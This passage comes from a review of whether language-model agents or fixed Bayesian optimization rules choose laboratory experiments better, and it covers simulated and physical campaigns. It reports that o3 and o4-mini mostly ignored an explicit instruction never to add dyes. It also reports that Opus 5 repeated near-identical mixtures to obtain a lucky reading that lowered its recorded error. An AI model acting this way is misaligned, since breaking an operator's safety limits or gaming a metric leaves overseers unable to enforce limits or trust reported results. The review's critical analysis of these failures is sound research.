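LLMNN beats the plain agent on most gene datasets, even when a small model names the centers. But Linear UCB still wins on five of the eight datasets, by a large margin on Sanchez Down and ionization energy.

Random centers do much worse, so the language model's centers help. This could be because of the model's knowledge of biology or because it uses the results. Gupta and colleagues published the transcript of an LLMNN run on IL2 that suggests using the results matters. The first round found 13 hits. For the next round, the model chose the first five hits listed, in order, as centers. The software tested their neighbors and found more than 50 new hits. Over 20 of these were parts of the ribosome, as was one of the five centers.

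So in this run the results did guide the search. With shuffled first-round outcomes, a list of five reported hits would have contained only about 0.5 true hits on average ($5 \times 13/128$). But a short program could also copy earlier hits from the list and use them as centers from the second round on. Comparing the language model with that program would show what the model adds after its first suggestions.

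### Newer models with the results hidden

Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026) responded to this work with 800 independently replicated experiments in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* Their agent looks for genes that, when switched off, change the appearance of cells in a given way. The task uses Cell Painting, which stains cells with fluorescent dyes and measures their appearance under a microscope. According to the abstract, an agent with access to results made 53.4% more discoveries than one relying only on its training. Owkin's *Towards AI scientists that learn from the lab*, the company's own account of the study, reports that agents with results found 166% to 185% more of these genes than random selection.

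Seeing the results helped much less in a larger collection of gene screens. In *Biology-in-the-loop*, Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026) at the biotechnology company Genentech tested models released in 2026 on 20 recent CRISPR screens, with ten rounds of 100 genes. They scored each selector by its enrichment factor, the number of hits found divided by the number expected from random selection. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.71 with the results and 4.38 without them, and GLM-5.1 scored 4.00 and 3.65. Hiding the results reduced the number of hits these models found by only 7% to 9%.

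The difference between 8% and 53% may reflect how much the models know in advance. A description such as "genes that regulate interleukin-2" points to a large literature, while an unusual cell shape may suggest few genes until the first results arrive. The two studies also used different agents, so this explanation is tentative.

Edwards and colleagues' results also limit the claim that classical methods do better. Two methods that fit a new surrogate to each screen, BioBO and Probability-of-Hit, scored 2.59 and 2.41. Gemini easily beat both without seeing any outcomes. In the same test, LLMNN scored 2.39 and Wainrib and colleagues' agent scored 2.76, although scores from such reruns depend on the language model behind each method.

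A simple rule did much better when it could use data from earlier screens. The researchers used 1,349 past screens to fit a matrix factorization, which learns which genes tend to be hits together, and always tested the genes with the highest predicted chance of a hit. This scored 4.49, slightly above Gemini without results and slightly below Gemini with them. But it found its hits later in the campaign, which would matter to a laboratory that could run only two or three rounds.

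Another comparison suggests that Gemini does not use all the information in the results. Edwards and colleagues had Gemini choose genes for three rounds, then switched to AssayFormer, a network trained on the past screens to choose genes from a history of outcomes. The switch raised the score from 4.71 to 5.67, while AssayFormer alone scored 4.83. Some of this gain comes from AssayFormer's training on past screens, but in one example its fourth batch contained 11 hits when it was given the earlier outcomes and 7 when it was not.

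### Repeating the shuffle with a reasoning model

Chan and Mora Jimenez (2026), in *Prior or Feedback?*, repeated the shuffled-results test with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model that reasons before answering. In each campaign, the model had 20 trials to choose 12 settings for fine-tuning a neural operator, a network that approximates the solutions of differential equations.

They did not rerun whole campaigns. They took 18 recorded ones, went back to an early, a middle and a late decision in each, shuffled the scores in the history and asked the model for its next proposal again. They measured how far the new proposal $a'$ was from the recorded one $a$:

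$$d(a, a') = \frac{1}{12}\left(\sum_{j\ \text{numeric}} |\bar{a}_j - \bar{a}'_j| + \sum_{j\ \text{categorical}} \mathbb{1}[a_j \neq a'_j]\right)$$

The bars mean that each numeric setting is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Changing one categorical setting, such as the type of loss function, adds $1/12$, or 0.083.

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and it may also react to the prompt's formatting. Chan and Mora Jimenez therefore repeated some prompts unchanged and others with the scores in scientific notation (0.0129 became 1.29e-2). The new notation had no overall effect beyond the normal variation between answers. Shuffling moved the proposal by a further 0.085 (95% interval 0.073 to 0.108), about one categorical setting, and the effect was positive in all 18 campaigns.

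So this model's choices depend on which result belongs to which experiment. But the researchers did not train anything with the new proposals, so they can't say whether the true results led to better choices than the shuffled ones. The model's final scores don't show this either. It beat the classical optimizer TPE in 35 of 36 campaigns, but its first proposal, made before it had any results, typically already beat 92% of randomly chosen settings.

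A shuffled-results test on part of a combined system was inconclusive. *FGSS-BO* (2026) describes a system in which a language model maintains hypotheses about the problem while a LLAMBO surrogate predicts outcomes. The shuffle affected only the hypotheses, and the surrogate kept the true results. Over six pairs of runs, true results led to a slightly better final outcome and shuffled results to slightly faster progress, but both differences could easily be zero. The surrogate may have compensated for the false hypotheses, so the test provides little evidence about the language model itself.

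### What would show useful learning

Researchers have used two standards for passing the shuffled-results test. In *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck*, Hur and Lee (2026) say that an agent passes if its selections change when the outcomes are shuffled. DeepSeek V4 Pro meets that standard. Gupta and colleagues asked whether the agent finds fewer hits when the outcomes are shuffled. This is harder to show, because an agent can react to every result and still react badly. LLAMBO, for example, kept choosing settings that ran out of memory even though its prompts listed the failed trials. Hur and Lee cite Gupta and colleagues as showing that shuffling leaves the selections of BioDiscoveryAgent and LLAMBO unchanged. However, that study counted hits instead of comparing selections, and it did not run LLAMBO.

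A better experiment would run complete campaigns with true results, with no results and with shuffled results. If $V$ is the average number of hits, the gap that Gupta and colleagues measured has two parts:

$$V_{\text{true}} - V_{\text{shuffled}} = (V_{\text{true}} - V_{\text{none}}) + (V_{\text{none}} - V_{\text{shuffled}})$$

Shuffling deprives an agent of the benefit of learning from real results and also harms it if it believes the false ones. Hiding the results only removes the benefit, so shuffling should normally reduce hits more than hiding does for an agent that trusts its results. Gupta and colleagues' data make it unlikely that shuffling reduced Claude 3.5 Sonnet's hits by more than about 6%, whereas hiding the results reduced the 2026 models' hits by 7% to 9%. This suggests that newer models learn somewhat more, although the screens and the number of rounds were different.

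Comparison with an agent that receives no results is more important for very capable models. Such a model might notice that the shuffled outcomes contradict well-known biology and ignore them, so its score would stay the same even though it learns from true results. According to Chan and Mora Jimenez, Wainrib and colleagues used both this comparison and a permuted-feedback control, so their design comes closest to the full experiment.

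Even if the language model clearly benefits from seeing results, that would not show that it should choose the experiments, since a fixed rule also learns from results. To compare the two, an experimenter could stop a replayed campaign after three rounds and give the same history to the agent and to a rule such as Linear UCB. Both would choose the next batch from a shortlist that the language model drew up before the first result, so that the rule has some of the model's prior knowledge. If the rule's batch contains as many hits as the agent's, the laboratory gains nothing by letting the agent choose that batch.

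## Combined systems: a language model's knowledge under a fixed rule

A fixed rule can choose experiments from a language model's shortlist. If this kept most of the model's advantage, developers who prefer readable rules for safety would lose little by keeping them. Sorting combined systems by which part makes the final choice of experiments helps show whether it does.

In one group the rule commits, and the language model supplies something the rule works with:

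- features, which are numerical descriptions of the candidates for the surrogate
- a prior, which says where good results probably lie
- starting points for the campaign
- candidates for the rule to rank

In the other group, which includes Centaur and Sara, the language model may override the rule by replacing the optimizer's proposal. La Agente Óptima and LLMNN, by Gupta and colleagues, fit neither group neatly because the model and a fixed procedure choose experiments together.

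Like an agent that sets $\beta$, a model that gives the rule a shortlist of one decides the outcome without committing anything.

### Features from a language model

A language model can convert a text description of a molecule or reaction into a list of numbers for the kernel to compare.

*A Sober Look at LLMs for Material Discovery* (Kristiadi, Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of this. It compares eight language models with conventional molecular features on eight chemistry problems. The language models helped only if their training had included chemistry data.

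Ranković and Schwaller (2025), in *GOLLuM*, went further and trained the language model during the campaign. Their system writes each reaction as text, and the language model, with weights $\phi$, converts it into features. The software then adjusts $\phi$ and the kernel's parameters together to maximize the probability of the $n$ results so far:

$$\log p(\mathbf{y}) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{y}^\top \mathbf{K}_\phi^{-1}\mathbf{y} - \tfrac{1}{2}\log|\mathbf{K}_\phi| - \tfrac{n}{2}\log 2\pi$$

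Here $\mathbf{K}_\phi$ holds the kernel values between the measured reactions, plus the noise. The first term favors features that place reactions with similar yields close together. The second penalizes kernels flexible enough to fit almost any results. An acquisition function then chooses the next reaction.

On Buchwald–Hartwig reactions, this system found 43% of the top 5% of reactions in 50 iterations, compared with 24% when it used features from an untrained language model. The fixed rule chooses the experiments in both versions, so the comparison measures the value of better features, not the effect of letting the model choose. The system is harder to interpret, however, because an auditor can still recompute every score but can't easily tell why the network treats two reactions as similar.

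### LLINBO: checking each suggestion against a surrogate

In *LLINBO* (Chang, Azvar and colleagues, 2025), the language model suggests a complete experiment. A Gaussian process with the upper-confidence-bound rule determines what happens to the suggestion in one of three ways.

LLINBO-Transient chooses at random between the language model's suggestion and the fixed rule's. The probability of choosing the rule's suggestion in round $t$ of $T$ is $\min(t^2/T, 1)$. In a campaign of 60 experiments, an average of 4.7 therefore come from the model, all in the first seven rounds.

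LLINBO-Justify runs the model's suggestion only if its score is close enough to the best available:

$$\mathrm{UCB}(x_{\mathrm{LLM}}) > \max_x \mathrm{UCB}(x) - \psi_t$$

In the earlier yield example, candidates A, B and C had upper confidence bounds of 66, 70 and 68. If the model suggests A, the laboratory runs A when the tolerance $\psi_t$ is 5, but runs B when it is 3. The tolerance shrinks as the campaign goes on.

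LLINBO-Constrained leaves the choice to the rule but changes the surrogate. Suppose the model suggests C, with a predicted yield of 50 and an uncertainty of 9:

1. The software draws possible yields for C from the surrogate's prediction.
2. It keeps the draws above the highest predicted yield of any candidate, which is A's 64. About 6% of draws qualify.
3. For each draw it keeps, it refits the Gaussian process as if the laboratory had measured that yield at C, then averages the refitted models.
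4. The rule runs the candidate with the highest upper confidence bound under the average. If no draw qualified, it uses the original surrogate.

If $\beta$ is still 2 and the candidates are unrelated, C's score rises from 68 to about 75, which puts it ahead of B, so the rule selects C. The model's suggestion therefore determines which experiment is run, although the rule formally makes the choice. The number of draws in round $t$ falls as $10{,}000/t^2$, so only four remain in round 50. A suggestion like C would then have about a 22% chance of having any influence.

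### What "no harm" means

Chang and colleagues prove what they call a no-harm guarantee. However bad the language model's suggestions are, cumulative regret grows no faster than the standard bound for the upper-confidence-bound rule alone, apart from logarithmic factors for LLINBO-Constrained. "Harm" here means wasted experiments, so a suggestion to make something toxic would pass the check if the surrogate predicted a good yield.

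Like the bound for the rule alone, the guarantee gives little information about short campaigns. It also doesn't strictly cover the published tests, which used a different exploration multiplier from the one in the theorem. In a stress test with random suggestions, LLINBO-Transient and LLINBO-Constrained kept improving and generally beat random search, though random search is a weak baseline for a system containing a Gaussian process.

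### Does the rule keep the advantage?

GPT-3.5 alone often stopped improving early, while LLINBO with GPT-3.5 outperformed both the model and ordinary Bayesian optimization on almost all tasks. The newer GPT-5 mini alone performed about as well as Bayesian optimization, but LLINBO-Constrained still had the lowest regret on all three functions tested with that model, which had six to eight variables.

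Chang and colleagues also checked whether LLINBO's lead came only from its starting points. They gave ordinary Bayesian optimization the same starting points from GPT-5 mini and repeated each campaign 50 times. The points helped, but LLINBO-Transient and LLINBO-Constrained still had lower regret throughout. On the six-variable functions, LLINBO-Transient lets the language model choose only about seven of the 120 later experiments, so even a few suggestions made after seeing some results apparently helped.

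These tests come close to isolating the committing step because the same language model runs alone and inside LLINBO. But LLINBO also adds a Gaussian process, so two things change at once. Comparing LLINBO-Transient with LLINBO-Constrained keeps the language model and the Gaussian process the same, but LLINBO-Constrained consults the language model in every round and LLINBO-Transient only in a few.

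The results are encouraging for fixed rules, but the tests used standard functions with short descriptions. One description may have misled the model because it mentions "a large hole at the center" of the Ackley function, which the researchers had flipped so that the center was its peak.

In a physical trial, Chang and colleagues tuned a 3D printer to reduce unwanted plastic threads between two columns. LLINBO-Transient nearly eliminated the threads within ten prints and did better than the other methods, but each method ran only once.

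### BORA: the model takes over when progress stalls

BORA belongs to the group in which the model may override the rule. Cissé, Evangelopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Based Bayesian Optimization Research Assistant (BORA)*, built it with GPT-4o-mini. A campaign runs as follows:

1. The language model reads a description of the experiment and chooses five starting points.
2. A Gaussian process with expected improvement chooses experiments one at a time.
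3. If $m$ steps in a row each fail to improve the best result by 5%, the software checks the surrogate's average uncertainty. With 10 variables, $m$ starts at 7.
4. If the average is above half the highest uncertainty recorded so far, the language model proposes its own experiments. Between 30% and 50%, the rule generates five candidates and the model picks two. Below 30%, the rule continues alone.
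5. The software scores the model's intervention and adjusts $m$.

An intervention that produces a new best result scores 1. Otherwise, if the best result before it was $y_{\max}$ and the intervention reached only $y$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{(y_{\max} - y)/|y_{\max}|}}$$

Suppose the first intervention is a catalyst mixture that produces no hydrogen and scores 0.27. The trust score, an average of up to three recent scores, falls from its starting value of 0.9 to 0.58. The software then raises $m$ from 7 to 12, which delays the model's next turn.

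This score compares the model's suggestions with the best result so far, not with what the rule would have found. So late in a campaign, when improvements are rare, the model can lose trust even if its suggestions are better than the rule's.

BORA had the best overall results on six tasks, with 105 experiments per campaign and ten repeats. On a simulated hydrogen-production task, its cumulative regret was 47% lower than that of ColaBO, a Bayesian optimizer that accepts a prior. This comparison is relevant because GPT-4o-mini also wrote ColaBO's prior from the same task description. BORA did better on five of the six tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.20).

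ColaBO's prior could represent only one promising location and stayed fixed throughout the campaign, while BORA's language model could propose several and revise them as results came in. The two systems therefore differ in how much of the model's knowledge they use, as well as in which component makes the final choice of experiment.

### When the model did better alone

GPT-4o-mini on its own did worse than BORA, but stronger models did not. *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?* (Cissé, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested five reasoning models on two simulated problems.

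The first was the hydrogen problem, in which the selector chooses the amounts of nine additives and of P10, a catalyst that produces hydrogen from water under light. The simulator was a model fitted to 1,027 laboratory measurements, with a maximum of 28.37 micromoles per hour. The second was pétanque, a game in which the selector sets seven variables, such as speed and spin, to land a ball near a target, and a perfect throw scores 100.

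The table gives the average best result after 150 experiments, over 20 campaigns.

| Problem and language model | Bayesian optimization alone | Combined (BORA) | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen, batches of 10, o4-mini | 11.6 | **20.2** | 19.6 |
| Hydrogen, batches of 10, GPT-5 mini | 11.6 | **21.5** | 21.2 |
| Hydrogen, batches of 10, GPT-5 | 11.6 | **25.1** | 21.3 |
| Hydrogen, batches of 10, o3 | 11.6 | 25.3 | **26.2** |
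| Hydrogen, one at a time, o3 | 19.1 | 24.9 | **27.0** |
| Pétanque, batches of 10, o3 | 52.6 | 98.2 | **99.5** |

The fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 20.7 on the hydrogen problem in the combined system.

With batches of 10, o3's lead over the combined system on hydrogen is about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. With one experiment at a time, its lead is about 2.5 standard errors, and o3 alone found the exact optimum in 15 of 20 campaigns, compared with 2 for the combined system. GPT-5 shows the opposite pattern, mostly because several of its campaigns without the optimizer had very poor results.

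When both began from the same 50 experiments, o3 reached 24.6 and plain Bayesian optimization reached 12.0, so starting points don't explain o3's advantage.

But the optimizer had no information about what the variables were. Three were dyes and two were surfactants, and all five reduced hydrogen production. The optimizer had to learn this separately for each one, and many of its mixtures produced almost no hydrogen. In the combined system, these uninformed choices replaced some of o3's informed ones. The result therefore doesn't show that o3 would also beat an optimizer with the same information.

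After 50 experiments in one campaign, o3 wrote that the dyes and one of the surfactants sharply reduced production. A program could easily have used this information to set those variables to zero in the optimizer. Cissé and colleagues didn't test this in the follow-up, and they acknowledge that other versions of Bayesian optimization might do better.

The simulators also had no measurement noise. In one campaign, o3 reached the optimum through a series of very small adjustments, some of which raised production by less than 2%. In a laboratory, noise could hide gains that small, so o3's lead might be smaller.

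### Molecules and proteins

The best arrangement also depends on the task. *When Do LLMs Improve Bayesian Optimization?*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, compares language models alone, agents with tools, and classical methods. The models alone did badly on molecules written in SMILES, a text code for chemical structures. Agents with chemistry software and a statistical model to filter candidates overcame this problem. But when the task was to choose four amino acids in a protein, the reasoning models did very well alone, while the agents relied too heavily on their tools.

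A related preprint, *Bayesian Optimization for Biochemical Discovery with LLMs*, gives figures for the molecular tasks. In a search for molecules that bind to the enzyme TYK2, starting from poor candidates, the best agent found 54% of the top 2%. The best classical method found 32%, though this varied a lot between runs, and the best model without tools found 19%. On another target, starting from random candidates, the agent had no advantage over the classical method. The agent found 78%, the classical method 80% and the model without tools 61%.

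Neither set of results isolates the effect of the committing step, because the agents also differ from the models alone in their tools, statistical filter and data handling.

### Wrong knowledge and ignored instructions

Giving a rule the model's knowledge can worsen its results if the knowledge is wrong. In one test of the follow-up, Cissé and colleagues added their own 2020 paper on the hydrogen problem to the prompt of the combined system with GPT-5. After 25 experiments, the average best result was 18.5 with the paper and 7.5 without it, but after 150 experiments it was 21.8 with the paper and 25.1 without it.

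They suspect salt was the reason. The paper had dropped salt as unimportant, but the best mixture contains 1 milliliter of salt solution. An optimizer with salt fixed at zero could not find that mixture.

A prior that fades avoids this problem. An existing method, πBO, multiplies the acquisition score $\alpha(x)$ by a power of the prior $\pi(x)$:

$$\alpha_\pi(x) = \alpha(x)\,\pi(x)^{\beta/t}$$

Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the prior and is unrelated to the multiplier in the upper confidence bound. As $t$ grows, the exponent approaches zero, so the choice of experiment depends less on the prior and more on the results.

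Chang and colleagues tested πBO with a prior from a language model, and LLINBO beat it on two functions. But their settings made the prior very weak, so the test provides little evidence about a prior of reasonable strength. In a campaign of 20 experiments, $\beta$ was 0.2, so a tenfold higher prior probability raised a point's score by a factor of only 1.6 in the first round. By the last round this factor was 1.02.

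Safety limits should stay in force throughout a campaign, and it matters a great deal whether the language model or the fixed rule makes the final choice of experiment. In the same follow-up, Cissé and colleagues explicitly told the language models never to add dyes. GPT-5 obeyed in every campaign, but o3 obeyed in only 2 of 10 and o4-mini in none. The model that searched best was among the least reliable at following this instruction.

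A fixed rule can't add dyes if the search space doesn't include them. Software can enforce the same limit on a language model by rejecting any forbidden mixture. This works only for limits that a programmer can write down in advance. A readable rule keeps its advantage over a language model for hazards that nobody anticipated.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies keeps the model and its knowledge the same while changing only how the next experiment is chosen. In each round of such a study, the language model would read the task and the results so far, then list 20 candidates with a predicted outcome and an uncertainty for each. Software would combine these predictions with those of a Gaussian process, using a formula fixed beforehand. In the first version, a fixed rule would select the candidate with the highest expected improvement. In the second, the model would choose from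 the same list after seeing the same scores. In the third, the choice from the list would be random, to show how much the final choice matters.

Once the versions choose differently, their histories diverge, and the model's later lists may diverge too. Stopping some campaigns partway, as suggested earlier for the gene screens, would measure the effect of a single choice. Complete campaigns would measure the total effect, including any benefit from planning ahead.

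The experiment would need more repeats than usual. The final results of o3's hydrogen campaigns had a standard deviation of about 2.7 micromoles per hour. With 20 campaigns per version, a test could reliably detect only differences of at least about 2.4 micromoles per hour. Detecting a difference of 1 micromole per hour would take about 115 campaigns per version, which would be practical in simulation but not in most laboratories.

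## Laboratory campaigns

Researchers can rerun a simulated campaign hundreds of times, but a simulation contains only the difficulties that its writer put in. In a laboratory, two measurements of the same mixture differ, equipment fails, and a failure can look like a bad result. The outcomes are also new, so a language model can't have read them during training. However, most physical campaigns run only once, and many have no second selector on the same problem, so it is hard to tell whether a good result came from the selector or from luck.

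### From single experiments to whole campaigns

In 2023, Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues described Coscientist, an early example that connected GPT-4 to web search, equipment manuals, code execution and laboratory robots. It designed, planned and carried out chemical experiments. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a review, reports that Coscientist also used feedback to interpret measurements and repair its code. The review also describes LLM-RDF, which comes closer to the selection problem because it uses measured yields to choose the next reaction conditions.

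In February 2026, Smith, Wong and colleagues reported a longer campaign in which GPT-5 directed six rounds of experiments in a cloud laboratory, an automated facility that people operate over the internet. The aim was to lower the cost and increase the output of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with machinery extracted from cells. Möller and colleagues accept this as evidence that an agent can sustain a campaign over several rounds, but point out that such demonstrations depend on software built for one task and one platform.

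An agent can improve a process over six rounds and still choose worse experiments than a fixed rule would have. To find out whether it did, a laboratory has to run a second campaign with the same starting point, equipment and budget, using the rule to select the experiments.

*AI-guided high-throughput discovery of iridium- and ruthenium-free palladium-oxide catalysts* (2026) describes a combined system in which acquisition functions propose candidates and language models choose which to test first and how much to explore. The language models don't predict catalyst performance. Measuring how much they contribute to finding a good catalyst also requires a campaign without them.

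### Mixing dyes: a direct comparison

The most direct physical comparison of Bayesian optimization and a language model is the food-coloring study by Qin and colleagues. Both had the same equipment, targets and limit of 48 mixtures. The robot made the targets as random mixtures, so a match was always possible. A mixture matched if its absorbance was within the instrument's measurement error of the target's at all three wavelengths. The final error in the table is the root mean squared difference in absorbance between the best mixture and the target.

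| Target | Mixtures to match, Bayesian optimization | Mixtures to match, Opus 5 | Final error, Bayesian optimization | Final error, Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | **10** | 0.0055 | **0.0030** |
| 2 | 34 | **23** | **0.0040** | 0.0081 |
| 3 | no match in 48 | **11** | 0.0292 | **0.0100** |

Opus 5 matched every target sooner, but part of its lead comes from the starting points. The Bayesian optimizer spent its first 12 mixtures on random combinations, while Opus 5 began with only five, an equal mixture of the four liquids followed by each liquid on its own. Excluding these starting mixtures, the Bayesian optimizer needed 9 and 22 mixtures on the first two targets and Opus 5 needed 5 and 18, which reduces the lead from 11 mixtures to 4 on both. This correction is rough, because the random mixtures also gave the optimizer information, but it suggests that a better starting design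 would have helped the optimizer considerably.

Opus 5 also fitted models that suited the problem. Absorbance usually rises in proportion to the amount of dye, so at each wavelength it is roughly

$$y = a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 + a_3x_3 + a_4x_4$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_4$ are the volumes of the four liquids. If this were exact, measuring the four pure liquids would determine all four coefficients, and the agent could calculate the right mixture immediately. In practice, the readings level off at high dye concentrations. On target 3, Opus 5 noticed that a linear model fitted badly for this reason, switched to curves that level off, and soon found a match.

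The Bayesian optimizer used a separate Gaussian process for each wavelength, with a standard kernel that assumes only that the response is smooth. It had to learn from data that the response was linear, which a linear model assumes from the start. An engineer could give the optimizer the linear formula as a prior mean, or have a program fit several kinds of curve and keep the one that predicts best. Opus 5 could have run Bayesian optimization, since its Python environment included the software, but it never did.

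On target 3, the Bayesian optimizer settled on nearly identical red mixtures. Either an unlucky random start or an unsuitable surrogate could explain this.

Luck could also explain the overall result. If the two methods were equally good, the agent would win all three comparisons one time in eight. Six wins on six targets would happen by luck only one time in 64. Each campaign takes about four hours, so testing six targets with both methods would take 48 hours of robot time, twice what Qin and colleagues used. They acknowledge that a more confident conclusion may need further experiments.

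The final errors are less reliable than the number of mixtures needed for a match. Once Opus 5 concluded that the remaining error was mostly measurement noise, it began repeating nearly the same mixture to get a favorable reading. On target 3 it ran simulations to work out how best to do this. A lucky reading lowers the recorded error without improving the mixture. This had little effect on the number of mixtures needed, because on every target Opus 5 found its first match before its best reading. A laboratory can avoid the problem by measuring the winning mixture again and scoring only the new measurements.

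On average, Opus 5 took 19 seconds to choose a mixture and the Bayesian optimizer took 16, a small difference compared with the four and a half minutes or so the robot needed to make and measure it. Opus 5 cost $20.83 for all three campaigns, or about 14 cents per mixture.

### Chemists against GPT-5.1

A much harder physical test compared a language model with human experts. Yeow, Xiao and colleagues, in *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment* (2026), searched for the mixture that produces the most hydrogen from water under light. The selector could choose up to ten of 25 ingredients (13 liquids and 12 powders) for each vial. A mobile robot and several automated stations prepared and measured the vials in batches of 16.

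The campaign had three phases:

1. GPT-5.1 chose 20 batches, which were illuminated for an hour each.
2. The researchers shortened the illumination to 15 minutes, and three more batches established how the better mixtures performed under the new conditions.
3. Starting from these 368 results, the chemists and GPT-5.1 separately chose ten further batches, or 160 experiments each.

This comparison is well matched because both sides have the same history. It is close to the test suggested earlier for the gene screens, but with chemists in place of the fixed rule.

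Möller and colleagues report that the chemists explored more varied mixtures and found a catalyst that was more active on average than those from two independent runs of the language model. The chemists tested 88 distinct mixtures in their 160 experiments, and the language model tested 75 in one run and 64 in the other. The remaining experiments were repeats.

Yeow and colleagues also restarted GPT-5.1 at two points, 20 times at the first batch and 20 times at batch 24, the start of the third phase. They recorded the mixtures it proposed, 320 from each set of restarts, but did not make them. The table counts three recipes that contain ascorbic acid, a platinum salt and the surfactant SDS. The recipes differ in the light-absorbing material, nanoCOF2 or nanoCOF4, two of the four porous organic semiconductors among the ingredients.

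| Light absorber in the recipe | Proposals at batch 1 | Proposals at batch 24 |
|---|---|---|
| nanoCOF2 | 2 | 194 |
| nanoCOF4 (chemists' best) | 3 | 2 |
| nanoCOF2 and nanoCOF4 (language model's best) | 0 | 3 |

GPT-5.1 clearly responded to its results. The nanoCOF2 recipe was almost absent from its first proposals but appeared in all 20 restarts once results showed that it worked. No published dataset could have supplied the answer. The model then stayed close to that recipe, although it was instructed to look for substantial improvements and not to search too narrowly around the current best.

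The chemists' first idea was to keep the leading recipe but replace nanoCOF2 with each of the other three materials. Their best catalyst used nanoCOF4 in place of nanoCOF2. GPT-5.1 proposed that combination in fewer than 1% of its mixtures at batch 24. A simple program that tries one substitution at a time could have found the same combination of ingredients, though not necessarily the right amounts.

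The model's narrow search may be partly due to another instruction. Because the measurements were noisy, the researchers told the model to check for unreliable results and repeat experiments where necessary, which they acknowledge increased the number of duplicates. But the chemists also repeated many experiments, testing most of their early mixtures three times, and still explored more widely.

The model also made chemical errors. In the restarts, it often treated the platinum salt as pure platinum, although only about 40% of the salt's mass is platinum. An experiment meant to contain 15% platinum would then contain about 6%. Möller and colleagues note that errors like this went unnoticed until people inspected the model's reasoning. A Gaussian process wouldn't need this conversion, because it would choose the amount of salt directly from measured hydrogen production.

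The model's prior knowledge also depended on the background material the chemists gave it. With ten files of this material, it identified the key paper on these materials in all 20 restarts. Without the files, it found that paper in only a quarter of restarts, and in half it found another paper reporting that SDS harms hydrogen production in a similar system. SDS turned out to be part of the best recipes, and the model suggested it in 14 of the 20 restarts with the files but in only 4 without them.

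### What the numbers left out

In the first phase, the most productive mixtures made so much hydrogen that they saturated the detector, which then underestimated their output. A saturated detector can give nearly the same reading for a good catalyst and an excellent one, so any selector that relies on those readings has trouble ranking them. Yeow and colleagues recognized the saturation from split peaks on the detector's chart. GPT-5.1 received only the area of each peak, which does not show the split. A Gaussian process would have had the same limitation.

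The chemists could also see changes in the liquids that the model could not, so some of their advantage may come from better information rather than better reasoning. Giving a language model images and raw instrument data could narrow this gap. These inputs would be harder to give to a standard acquisition rule.

Using the model mainly saved time. Möller and colleagues report that the chemists spent 34.7 person-hours thinking about their 160 experiments, while the model took about one hour and ran experiments at twice the rate. But a fixed rule would save this time too, since the Bayesian optimizer in the dye study needed only seconds per choice. None of the three phases used Bayesian optimization to choose experiments, so the campaign doesn't show whether a fixed rule would have done better than GPT-5.1 or the chemists.

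Restarting the model is an easy way to learn something about a campaign that was run only once. The real first batch differed from the 20 restarted ones about as much as they differed from one another, so it was typical. The restarts can't show how later results would have varied, because nobody made the mixtures proposed in them. The researchers had no equivalent check for the chemists, and another team of chemists might have done better or worse.

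### An agent that sets up the optimizer

Möller and colleagues first tested whether La Agente Óptima's division of work, in which language models supervise a Bayesian optimization program, improves results. They compared four arrangements on a six-variable Ackley function and on a complete table of 1,728 measured arylation reactions. They ran each arrangement three times on each problem, with 60 experiments per run.

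In the full system, a specialist agent writes the program and the main agent runs it. In the other versions, the main agent writes the program itself, calls the optimizer one step at a time without a program, or builds its own optimizer. The Ackley score runs from 0 to 1, with 1 at the optimum.

| Arrangement | Ackley score | Arylation runs reaching 90% yield | Average language-model cost per run |
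|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist writes the program | **0.770** | 3 of 3 | $1.61 |
| Main agent writes the program | 0.557 | 3 of 3 | $0.83 |
| Main agent calls the optimizer step by step | 0.319 | 3 of 3 | $1.42 |
| Main agent builds its own optimizer | 0.411 | 1 of 3 | $0.26 |

On the original Ackley scale, where the optimum is zero, the best and worst scores correspond to regrets of about 5.1 and 15.2. The step-by-step version had access to the same optimization software as the full system, so access to a good optimizer wasn't enough. One possible explanation is that the language model had to relay every proposal and result itself. But the agents also chose their own settings, so poor settings may explain part of the difference, and with only three runs, chance could also have had a large effect.

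The choice of language model made a similar difference. When Möller and colleagues changed the specialist but kept the main agent and optimization software the same, the average Ackley score ranged from 0.363 with GLM-5.1 to 0.772 with Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4 scored 0.770 and was the most consistent across the two problems, although they had developed the system around it. In 7 of 48 runs, the system failed to run exactly 60 experiments.

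So even when a fixed rule chooses the experiments, a language model that sets up the rule can strongly influence the result. These tests don't show whether the language model sets it up as well as a human expert would, because no version used a program written by a person. They also don't compare the rule's choices with those a language model would make.

### A failed measurement recorded as a bad result

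The first physical campaign with La Agente Óptima used only two ingredients, ethanol and SDS, and sought a mixture whose droplets meet a surface at an angle of 65° ± 1°. The agent chose two starting mixtures from the literature, and Bayesian optimization chose the next ones. An operator approved the work in small stages. *Molecular LLM Agents* considers a system less autonomous if it requires approval before routine experiments, but not if it only has human monitoring or an emergency stop. By that standard, this campaign was less autonomous than the dye campaigns.

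The specialist's program contained a serious mistake. Whenever an experiment failed, it recorded an angle of 180°, far from the target. The equipment could not prepare one proposed mixture, which contained 60% ethanol. After the program recorded 180° for it, the next eight proposals all contained less than 20% ethanol.

Two more failures happened between 30% and 36% ethanol, close to the best results so far. The mixtures were fine this time, but a light behind the droplet had shifted, and the camera software could no longer find the droplet's outline. The program again recorded 180°.

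The formula for a Gaussian process shows how damaging this is. Suppose the surrogate expects an angle of 75° everywhere, and two neighboring mixtures have a correlation of 0.8. If the noise is negligible, one false reading of 180° changes the prediction for the neighbor to

$$75 + 0.8 \times (180 - 75) = 159$$

degrees. The rule then avoids the neighbor, even if its true angle is 68°.

The experimentalist found the problem with the light but did not tell the agent. After reviewing the results, the agent concluded that a failed measurement should count as missing data, and it proposed a new campaign that kept the 18 valid results and retried failed measurements. The next five experiments ran without trouble. In their abstract, Möller and colleagues say that the agent "identified and corrected a mid-run measurement failure", but it corrected a mistake in the program that its own specialist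 had written. A person who had written the program to treat failures as missing data would have avoided the problem.

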